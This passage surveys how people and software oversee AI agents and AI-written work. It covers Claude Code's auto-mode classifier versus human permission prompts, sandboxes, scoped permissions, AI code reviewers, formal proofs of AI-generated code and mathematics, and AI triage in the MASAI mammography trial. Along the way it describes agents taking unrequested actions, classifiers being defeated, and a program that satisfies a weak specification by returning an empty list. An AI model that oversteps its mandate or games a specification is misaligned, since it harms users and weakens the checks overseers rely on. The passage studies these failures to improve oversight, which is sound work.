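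The 17% is a rough estimate, since a sample of 52 is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

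Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had turned off approval prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully checked every action. Whether auto mode is an improvement therefore depends on how well people check.

### People and software on the same commands

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, citing an experiment on how well people check permission prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on code in a test environment. They knew it was an evaluation but were not told what it measured. Once per session, the company replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The planted command was a seeded error, like the old mammograms that Evans and colleagues slipped into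 a clinic's queue.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers caught six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
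|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, people and software caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person who answered every prompt would have raised the software's coverage by only 0.6 percentage points. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people too. People caught six of those 116 commands, but would have caught about 17 if they had done as well as they did on the other commands.

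People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the software's catch rate stayed about the same. This resembles the vigilance decrement, though people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which may explain part of the decline. Fatigue from the session can't explain the low early rate, but many testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work.

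Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had an interest in the result. It does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment, and auto mode could have caught dangerous commands by blocking many harmless ones too. The March false-positive rate of 0.4% makes that unlikely, but it came from an earlier version and from Anthropic's own employees.

The testers also had no project of their own at stake, so they would lose nothing by approving a command that wiped a test environment. A programmer who sees the name of her own database in a prompt has a strong reason to stop.

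People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. But they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third were for something the user had not requested. Programmers usually see more prompts, which are harder to read and nearly always for harmless actions.

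Another group in Yan's study saw only ten of the 18 actions, because a language model had approved the other eight. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the users, who approved 46% of them. So even when software catches a problem, much of the benefit can be lost if a person then approves the action. Some of these approvals were probably reasonable, since 84% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few travellers would mind.

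Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. The comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and a language model graded the harm.

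Outside researchers have defeated the classifier in tests. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

The experiment is good evidence that auto mode works better than approving prompts out of habit, but it doesn't show that auto mode works better than a careful programmer checking a few important commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anyone who follows this advice needs a way to keep the few important commands from getting lost among hundreds of routine ones.

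### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, so fewer of its actions need approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code that uses operating system features to restrict shell commands. A command, and any program it starts, can change files only in the current project folder and connect only to approved websites. The user sees a prompt only when a command or program tries to go beyond these limits.

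The sandbox needs to limit both network connections and file access. With unrestricted connections, an agent that had read a password could send it to an attacker, and with unrestricted file access, it could change the system files that keep it inside the sandbox. In internal testing at Anthropic, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

A sandbox enforces its limits without judging what the user meant, and it works as well on the thousandth command as on the first. Anthropic makes a similar argument for limiting an agent's access as well as supervising its actions, because any probabilistic defence will miss something. But an agent can still do damage within those limits. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 58% of the incidents and attacks affected only files inside the project, which this kind of sandbox lets an agent change. Anthropic also warns in its documentation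 that data can leak through any network access a sandbox allows.

Sandboxes also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues describe some that stopped programmers from running tests or building programs. The agent then asks to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and repeated requests push people to turn the sandbox off. A company can reduce these requests by setting limits to suit each project, but someone has to set them and keep them up to date.

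Zhong and colleagues built an alternative called YoloFS, which lets the agent work freely but stores its changes separately until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed. In 11 tasks where an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged files, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the damage as normal, but the user could still reject the changes. YoloFS can't reverse a password leak, so it prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

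On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. A program stood in for the user and approved every request, so this result measures how often the software interrupts, not how well people decide. A real user would have one review at the end instead of many along the way, but might accept a long list of changed files as automatically as they would approve a command.

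### Plans and narrower permissions

Asking people to approve a whole plan also reduces the number of decisions, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans. A plan describes the work in terms the user knows, so she can usually tell whether it matches what she wanted. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rate doesn't show that they are better at noticing danger. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during the task rather than only at the end. That finding is about preference. Nobody appears to have planted dangerous steps in plans to measure how many of those steps people catch.

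Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. Software would have to compare each action with the plan to check that, as auto mode's classifier compares actions with the user's messages. A detailed plan might make the comparison easier, since many of the classifier's misses came from interpreting vague requests too broadly.

Another option is to let people approve a kind of action once, within limits. Many agents already offer an "always allow" button, but it often covers too much. A user who allows file searches so that an agent can find a price list may also be allowing it to search the whole computer. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a tool that offers narrower choices, such as searching only the sales folder. It asks again only when an action goes outside what the user has approved.

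In a test of ConLeash, 16 people each used both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. With ConLeash, they chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. As a result, 41.9% of the agent's actions ran without a new question. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

The study did not measure whether people caught more dangerous actions. Only three of the 16 participants had said beforehand that they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. But ConLeash doesn't require them to change this habit, because clicking the lasting permission without thinking gives the agent access to one folder instead of the whole computer.

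Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions containing 1,435 actions, of which 291 went beyond what the user had already approved. ConLeash detected 278 of these, or between five and six per session. Auto mode blocked only six, because it looks for dangerous actions and does not track which folders a user has approved. Many of the 291 were probably harmless. The two tools could be used together, but ConLeash would then bring back some of the approval prompts that auto mode removes.

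Broad rules set in advance worked less well. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, understandably, because one rule for spending money covered both the airport ride they had requested and the lounge pass they had not.

This group blocked 97 of 245 unrequested actions (40%), fewer than the people who approved each action separately. When a rule sent an unrequested action back to them, they approved it two thirds of the time. Yan does not establish why, but writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment ended, so the groups may have differed from the start. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time, because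 people had to set them up.

### Prompts that show consequences

Some decisions will still reach a person, and a better prompt can help with those. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the file name is ordinary, and the prompt doesn't show the earlier copying step, so an attentive user could easily approve the request.

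Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
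| The exact details, the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the best prompt, people approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as with the short description. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The extra gain from stating the combined effect instead of showing the full log could be due to chance, since the estimated difference ranged from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. People also refused slightly more legitimate requests when they had more information.

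Even with the best prompt, people in this study approved about one in four unsafe requests. They would probably miss a larger share in practice because of the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss problems more often when they are rare. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, while real agents rarely make unsafe requests.

The prompt is also only as reliable as the software that writes it. In a separate test, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to track where data came from detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If the monitor misses a step, the user sees a prompt that looks complete but isn't, which may be worse than one that obviously leaves things out.

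Software can also test a command by running it on a disposable copy of the project. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that does this with the network disconnected, then gives a language model a short report of what changed. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damaged files and 102 matching tasks with a harmless version of the tool. With the report, the share of dangerous tasks in which damage occurred fell from 17.6% to 7.8%, and the share of harmless tasks the model blocked fell from 61.8% to 1.0%.

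The approver in that experiment was software, and nobody has shown that people would improve as much. But a person who sees only the command, like the model without the report, can't tell the harmful version from the harmless one because they look identical. Caper's method doesn't work for everything, because a tool may behave differently in the copy. A command that needs the network can't finish there, although the report shows what it tried to connect to.

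More informative prompts take about twice as long to answer as simple ones. If a programmer's agent ran 500 commands a day, spending 33.2 seconds on each would take her 4.6 hours. If a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.4% screened the commands first, she would see about two false alarms a day, along with the dangerous commands it caught. She could read those carefully in a few minutes, but she would never see the dangerous commands the classifier missed.

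## Checking AI-written code and mathematical proofs

Approval prompts and sandboxes limit the damage a coding agent's commands can do, but someone still has to check whether the code it writes is correct. Programmers usually do this through a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reads before it becomes part of the program. Software already does much of the checking, and it can sometimes prove that a program meets a stated requirement for every possible input. People then have to check that the requirement is right.

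### The growing review load

Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that large companies had too few code reviewers even before agents began proposing changes. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite three measurements of what has happened since. When 806 open-source projects adopted the coding agent Cursor, they added nearly four times as many lines of code in the first month as before, but the increase was gone after two months. In another project, a developer submitted as many agent-written pull requests in three days as in the previous three years without an agent. Records from more than 10,000 developers show that the time spent reviewing each pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

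AI can therefore increase both the number of outputs and the time it takes to review each one. If a team receives 50% more pull requests and each takes 91% longer to review, it needs nearly 2.9 times as many reviewer hours. The records don't show why reviews take longer. AI-written changes may be larger, or reviewers may struggle with code that no colleague can explain.

AI-written bug reports create a similar backlog. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. By late May, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them (8%) and confirmed 1,726 (91% of those reviewed). The 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so the remaining reports may be less accurate. Fixing the bugs takes longer still. Anthropic (2026) reports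 on its disclosure dashboard that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 629.

Mythos's severity ratings were a poor guide to which reports deserved attention first. Among 27 published vulnerabilities, Mythos rated eight as critical, and outside reviewers upheld only one of those ratings. The software's maintainers gave a low rating to one flaw that Mythos had rated critical, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. The maintainers knew how people used the software, which is hard to learn from the code.

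### Confident reviewers who missed defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made an obvious error that caused automatic tests to fail, and in two it made a silent error that the tests missed. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

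They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with available results (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they failed as when they succeeded.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the required tests, but many of their checks could not have exposed the defect. One task was to calculate a member's balance from a list of charges, some refunded or cancelled, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would pass. A test with a £40 charge followed by a £40 refund would expose the defect, because the balance should be zero and the faulty code would give £40.

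A check is informative only if defective code is likely to fail it. Suppose one change in five contains a defect, and correct code always passes. If defective code passes a generic check 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a defect only from 20% to about 19%. If defective code passes a targeted check 10% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 2%. A pass looks the same on the screen for both checks, which may be why people felt equally confident after either.

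The table shows how far people got with the silent defects. Between the two rounds, they learned how their first three solutions had done.

| Step reached | Round 1 (36 defects) | Round 2 (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

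In each round, someone fixed one more defect without a targeted check. People did extra checking about as often in the second round as in the first, but they fixed 51% of the defects, up from 28%. Some of the gain may come from practice. Their confidence barely changed, so the feedback seems to have improved their checking more than their sense of when they had checked enough. In five cases across the two rounds, people produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

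An obvious error also made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the difference is tentative.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though part of that difference may be the time needed to make the fix. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded, so keystrokes would have been a poor measure of who was reading carefully.

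Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% is not a general detection rate. The tasks were short and nobody depended on the code, so participants had less reason to be careful than they would at work. But four of the six tasks contained a defect. If defects are rarer in ordinary work, the prevalence effect would make people miss a larger share of them.

### Type checks and tests

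Jarmak recommends giving each check to the simplest mechanism that can do it. For code, that usually means a type check first, then tests. For example, suppose an agent writes a program to sort a list of payments from smallest to largest, but the program also discards duplicates. Given payments of £50, £20 and £50, it returns only £20 and £50.

A type checker can confirm, without running a program, that each part receives and returns the right kind of data for every input. It would reject a sorting program that returned a customer's name instead of a list of numbers. But a faulty sorting program would still pass if it took and returned a list of numbers.

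A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. The faulty program passes a test on the list 30, 10, 20, but it would fail a test on a list with a repeated payment. Tests show how the program behaves only on the inputs someone tries. There are about 10 to the power of 96 possible lists of ten 32-bit numbers, so nobody can try them all.

Fuzzing tools generate test inputs automatically. They are good at finding crashes, but the faulty sort doesn't crash. Purely random inputs would also rarely contain a duplicate. Among lists of ten random 32-bit numbers, only about one in 95 million would have one. A programmer who suspects duplicates might cause trouble can find the bug with a single test.

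*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a study of independent checks on agent-written programs, notes that tests can miss required behavior or require behavior that isn't in the specification. Both problems affect SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software problems whose tests people had screened for fairness. Shen and colleagues counted 14,446 agent-written patches that passed its tests. Stricter tests rejected 2,682 of them (18.6%), but some of those tests enforced details that were not in the problem descriptions.

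### AI reviewers

People can't read every code change, so some teams ask a second AI system to review the code. Shen and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with three Anthropic models and 90 agent-written patches for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 patches had passed the original tests, but after stricter tests and a later recheck, the researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewing models could read the code, run it and write their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering.

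| Share of wrong patches accepted | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

At high effort, Opus missed 45% of wrong patches and rejected 6% of correct ones, at about 12 cents a review. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, as the stricter tests suggest for Django, this reviewer would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%. That is a good return on 12 cents, but about one accepted patch in eleven would still be wrong.

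The reviewers may have done better than these figures suggest. An AI model that examined the 55 wrong patches judged that the problem description clearly required the tested behavior in only 6 cases and did not require it in 32. The reviewers may have been right to accept some of those 32. Without them, too few wrong patches remain to show that more effort helps.

AI reviewers find many more bugs when they are told what the code is supposed to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs in open-source software. It found 11 when given only the code and 20 when also given the rule the code had to obey. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt, so the test did not measure false alarms, and newer models had memorized many of the older bugs in training. But memorization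 could help with or without the rule, so it alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

A programmer can therefore help an AI reviewer by writing down what she wants, including requirements that seem too obvious to mention. If she wrote "Keep repeated payments," a reviewer of the sorting program would know to check whether the program drops any.

Like the people in the coding study, AI systems sometimes produce evidence of a defect and do not act on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. The model found that evidence against the error appeared before the failure in 72% of the runs, and that in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Most of the runs involved answering questions rather than writing code, and the model may have misread the records. Still, the result is a reason to make failed checks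 block a change automatically, instead of relying on someone to notice them.

### What a formal proof establishes

Formal verification can rule out faults that tests and reviewers miss. A programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then proves mathematically that the program always satisfies it. The proof covers even strange cases that nobody thought to test, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*.

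The payments example shows how a short argument can cover infinitely many lists. Suppose a correct program starts with an empty list and inserts payments one at a time, each after all the smaller ones and before all the larger ones.

1. The empty list is in order, because it has no payments to be out of order.
2. If the list is in order before an insertion, it is in order afterwards, because the program puts the new payment in the right place.
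3. The list is therefore in order after one payment, after two, and after any number.

A similar argument proves that no payment disappears, because every insertion adds one payment and removes none. A person or an AI system writes the argument in a language such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel can be far simpler than the AI system that wrote the proof, because it doesn't have to find the proof. An unreliable AI system can fail a thousand times without doing harm, because the kernel rejects the failed attempts.

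But the kernel checks the proof against the specification, and the specification may be wrong. If the specification for the sorting program requires only that the output be in order, an agent can write a program that always returns an empty list and prove that it meets the specification. The table compares three specifications for sorting.

| Specification | Returns an empty list | Discards duplicates | Sorts correctly |
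|---|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| The output is in order, and every amount in either list also appears in the other | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| The output is in order, and each amount appears as often as it did in the input | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

The second specification does not count the items in the lists, so the £50 payment can still disappear. The mistake is easy to make because the specification seems to require that both lists contain the same items. No kernel can detect the mistake, because the programmer's intention is not part of the proof.

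Checking whether a specification captures what the programmer intended requires judgement, but it is usually manageable because a specification can be much shorter than the program and its proof. The programmer can also test the specification by inventing bad programs, such as one that returns an empty list, and checking that the specification rejects them. If it accepts one, it is missing a requirement.

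Specifications for real applications are harder to write. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the argument, but Metz makes a similar point in *Cyber Defence*. Designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application, and a specification covers only what somebody thought to include.

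### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification used to take too much work to be practical for most software. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from a Google fuzzing project and that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

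Claude turned software libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report. It then proved that 239 entry points, where fuzzing software feeds in data, would not crash under stated conditions. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. Claude also found bugs that tests had missed for years, repaired them and proved the repaired versions. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, which ordinary tests would rarely use.

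These proofs guarantee much less than the seL4 proof, which covers what the software does as well as whether it crashes. A sorting program that discards duplicates could still run on every possible input without crashing. The new proofs also cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, on RISC-V chips in a simplified model of Linux. Most laptops and phones use other chips, which need different machine code. Still, a large class of crashes matters for security, and AI has made it practical to rule them out in far more projects than before.

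Rocq checks the 180 million lines of proof, so nobody needs to read them. But Claude also wrote the specifications, and a person should check those. If each of the 239 entry points had one specification, and each specification took an hour to review, one person could review them all in about six weeks.

Bugs can also lie outside the proof. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer fuzzed a verified version of zlib, a program for compressing files, and found two bugs. One was in a part that nobody had verified, and the other was in the software that runs Lean programs. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* explains that the company's first proof covered a mathematical model of its payment checks, not the code itself. The company later proved that the main function matched the model.

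Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that "formally verified" can mean very different things. A buyer should ask which property the developer proved, for which code and under what assumptions. These questions have short answers, so asking them takes far less time than reviewing the code.

### Mathematical proofs too long to read

Mathematicians have begun to divide the work in the same way. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof both as a paper and in Lean. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn an infinitely thin needle. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that people had previously proved Kakeya in up to three dimensions, and that OpenAI's result extends it to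 any number of dimensions.

Lean's kernel can check every step of a proof written in Lean, however long it is. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines long, so a person reading one line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 12 years to read it once. The organisation that develops Lean ran the kernel on the proof and announced the next day that it had "full confidence" in the result, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

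The kernel has had bugs, and one of them briefly produced a false result. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, an expert in formal verification, published an AI-assisted proof in Lean that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. Kumar's proof supposedly showed that an exception exists, but did not identify one. He then found that the same method could make Lean accept any false statement.

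ITHome's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026, in Chinese) reports that Lean's kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. Another researcher reduced the problem to a few lines of code and reported it, and Lean's developers released a fix the same day. Programmers have also written independent versions of the kernel in other languages. Lean's developers (2026) note that checking a proof with several of them gives extra protection, because a disagreement can expose a bug that no single version would reveal.

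Even a perfect kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone omits "positive", the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept a disproof of that statement, but the disproof would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

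Software can do part of this check when a trusted version of the statement already exists. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that after Claude wrote a Lean proof of the theorem, a comparison program confirmed that its statement matched the one in Lean's mathematical library. The proof also used only Lean's three standard axioms, so Claude had not added any extra assumptions. For a new theorem, a mathematician may have to read the statement and every unfamiliar definition it uses. This could take days for a result like local smoothing, but it is far less work than checking the whole proof.

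The formal proof may also differ from the paper that people read. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who read the paper may therefore be studying an argument that Lean never checked.

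Understanding a proof takes longer than verifying it. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, accepted that the Riemann hypothesis had been solved, but said, "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet" (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). Alpöge himself said he had presented a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. Someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true can rely on Lean, but mathematicians also want to learn why a result holds and find methods they can use elsewhere, which still requires reading the proof.

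Checking a proof in Lean doesn't settle who deserves credit either, because a proof that borrows an idea without acknowledgement is still valid. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end of their work on the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize. OpenAI produced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November but said it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on.

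## Breast-cancer screening: using AI to decide who gets a second reader

No program can prove that a mammogram, a breast X-ray, shows no cancer, so someone has to judge it. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every screening mammogram. They can take a doubtful case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

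The second reader rarely finds a cancer that the first reader missed, because few of the women screened have cancer. In southern Sweden, double reading detects cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, a programme needs about 2,300 second readings to find one more cancer.

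Many countries don't have enough breast radiologists to keep this up. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes them interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. The workload will probably grow, because recent guidelines extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies.

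Even two readers miss some cancers. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed clear, generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. When researchers looked back at the earlier mammograms, they found highly suspicious signs in 20% to 30% of interval cancer cases.

### The MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women took part at four screening sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 opted out. After each woman's X-ray, the hospital's image system randomly assigned her to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. The women and the staff who took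 the X-rays did not know the assignment, but the radiologists did. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its developer had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as in the region's ordinary double reading.

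For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots on the image. The radiologists saw the risk score from the start but had instructions to turn on the marks only after reading the image themselves. The software also flagged the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and the radiologists were to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The table combines these results with the number of interval cancers over the following two years, taken from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). A false positive here is a recalled woman who turned out not to have cancer. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true values reasonably compatible with the data.

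| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338, or 6.4 per 1,000 (5.7–7.1) | 262, or 5.0 per 1,000 (4.4–5.6) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110, or 2.1% (2.0–2.2) | 1,027, or 1.9% (1.8–2.1) | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 772, or 1.5% (1.4–1.6) | 765, or 1.4% (1.3–1.6) | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Interval cancers | 82, or 1.55 per 1,000 (1.23–1.92) | 93, or 1.76 per 1,000 (1.42–2.15) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
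| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |

Based on the meta-analysis, removing all second readers would have meant finding about 23 fewer cancers in a group this size. The radiologists with AI found 76 more than the other group, so the AI's scores and marks probably more than made up for the missing second readers. The trial tested both together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, and the researchers designed it to test non-inferiority, meaning whether a cheaper or easier method is, at worst, only slightly worse than the usual one. Before the trial began, they decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20, in return for the reading time saved. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading narrowly met that limit.

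The range also includes 1, which would mean no difference. According to the press text in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. The trial's results are compatible with a reduction of that size but don't establish that there was any reduction.

### Readings for 10,000 women

Screening 10,000 women with double reading takes 20,000 readings. In MASAI, 7.2% of mammograms in the AI group scored 10, so 720 of 10,000 women would get two readers and 9,280 would get one. That makes 10,720 readings, 46% fewer.

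The measured reduction was smaller, at 44%, for two reasons. The software failed to score 0.7% of mammograms, which then went to two readers. The researchers also counted the readings at consensus meetings, which AI did not reduce.

| Readings per 10,000 women | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Second reader, score of 10 | – | 720 |
| Second reader, no score | – | 70 |
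| Second reader, everyone | 10,000 | – |
| Consensus meetings, two readers each | 740 | 760 |
| Total | 20,740 | 11,550 |

The AI group therefore needs 9,190 fewer readings. Nobody timed the readings, but Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, which would make the saving about 184 hours.

Extra recalls use up a little of this saving. Ilse Vejborg, who heads the screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region, estimates that examining one recalled woman takes as long as 30 to 50 readings (Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*). The AI group had about 15 more recalls per 10,000 women, which would take as long as 450 to 750 readings, or 5% to 8% of the saving. Most of those extra recalls found a cancer.

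### Where the radiologists' attention went

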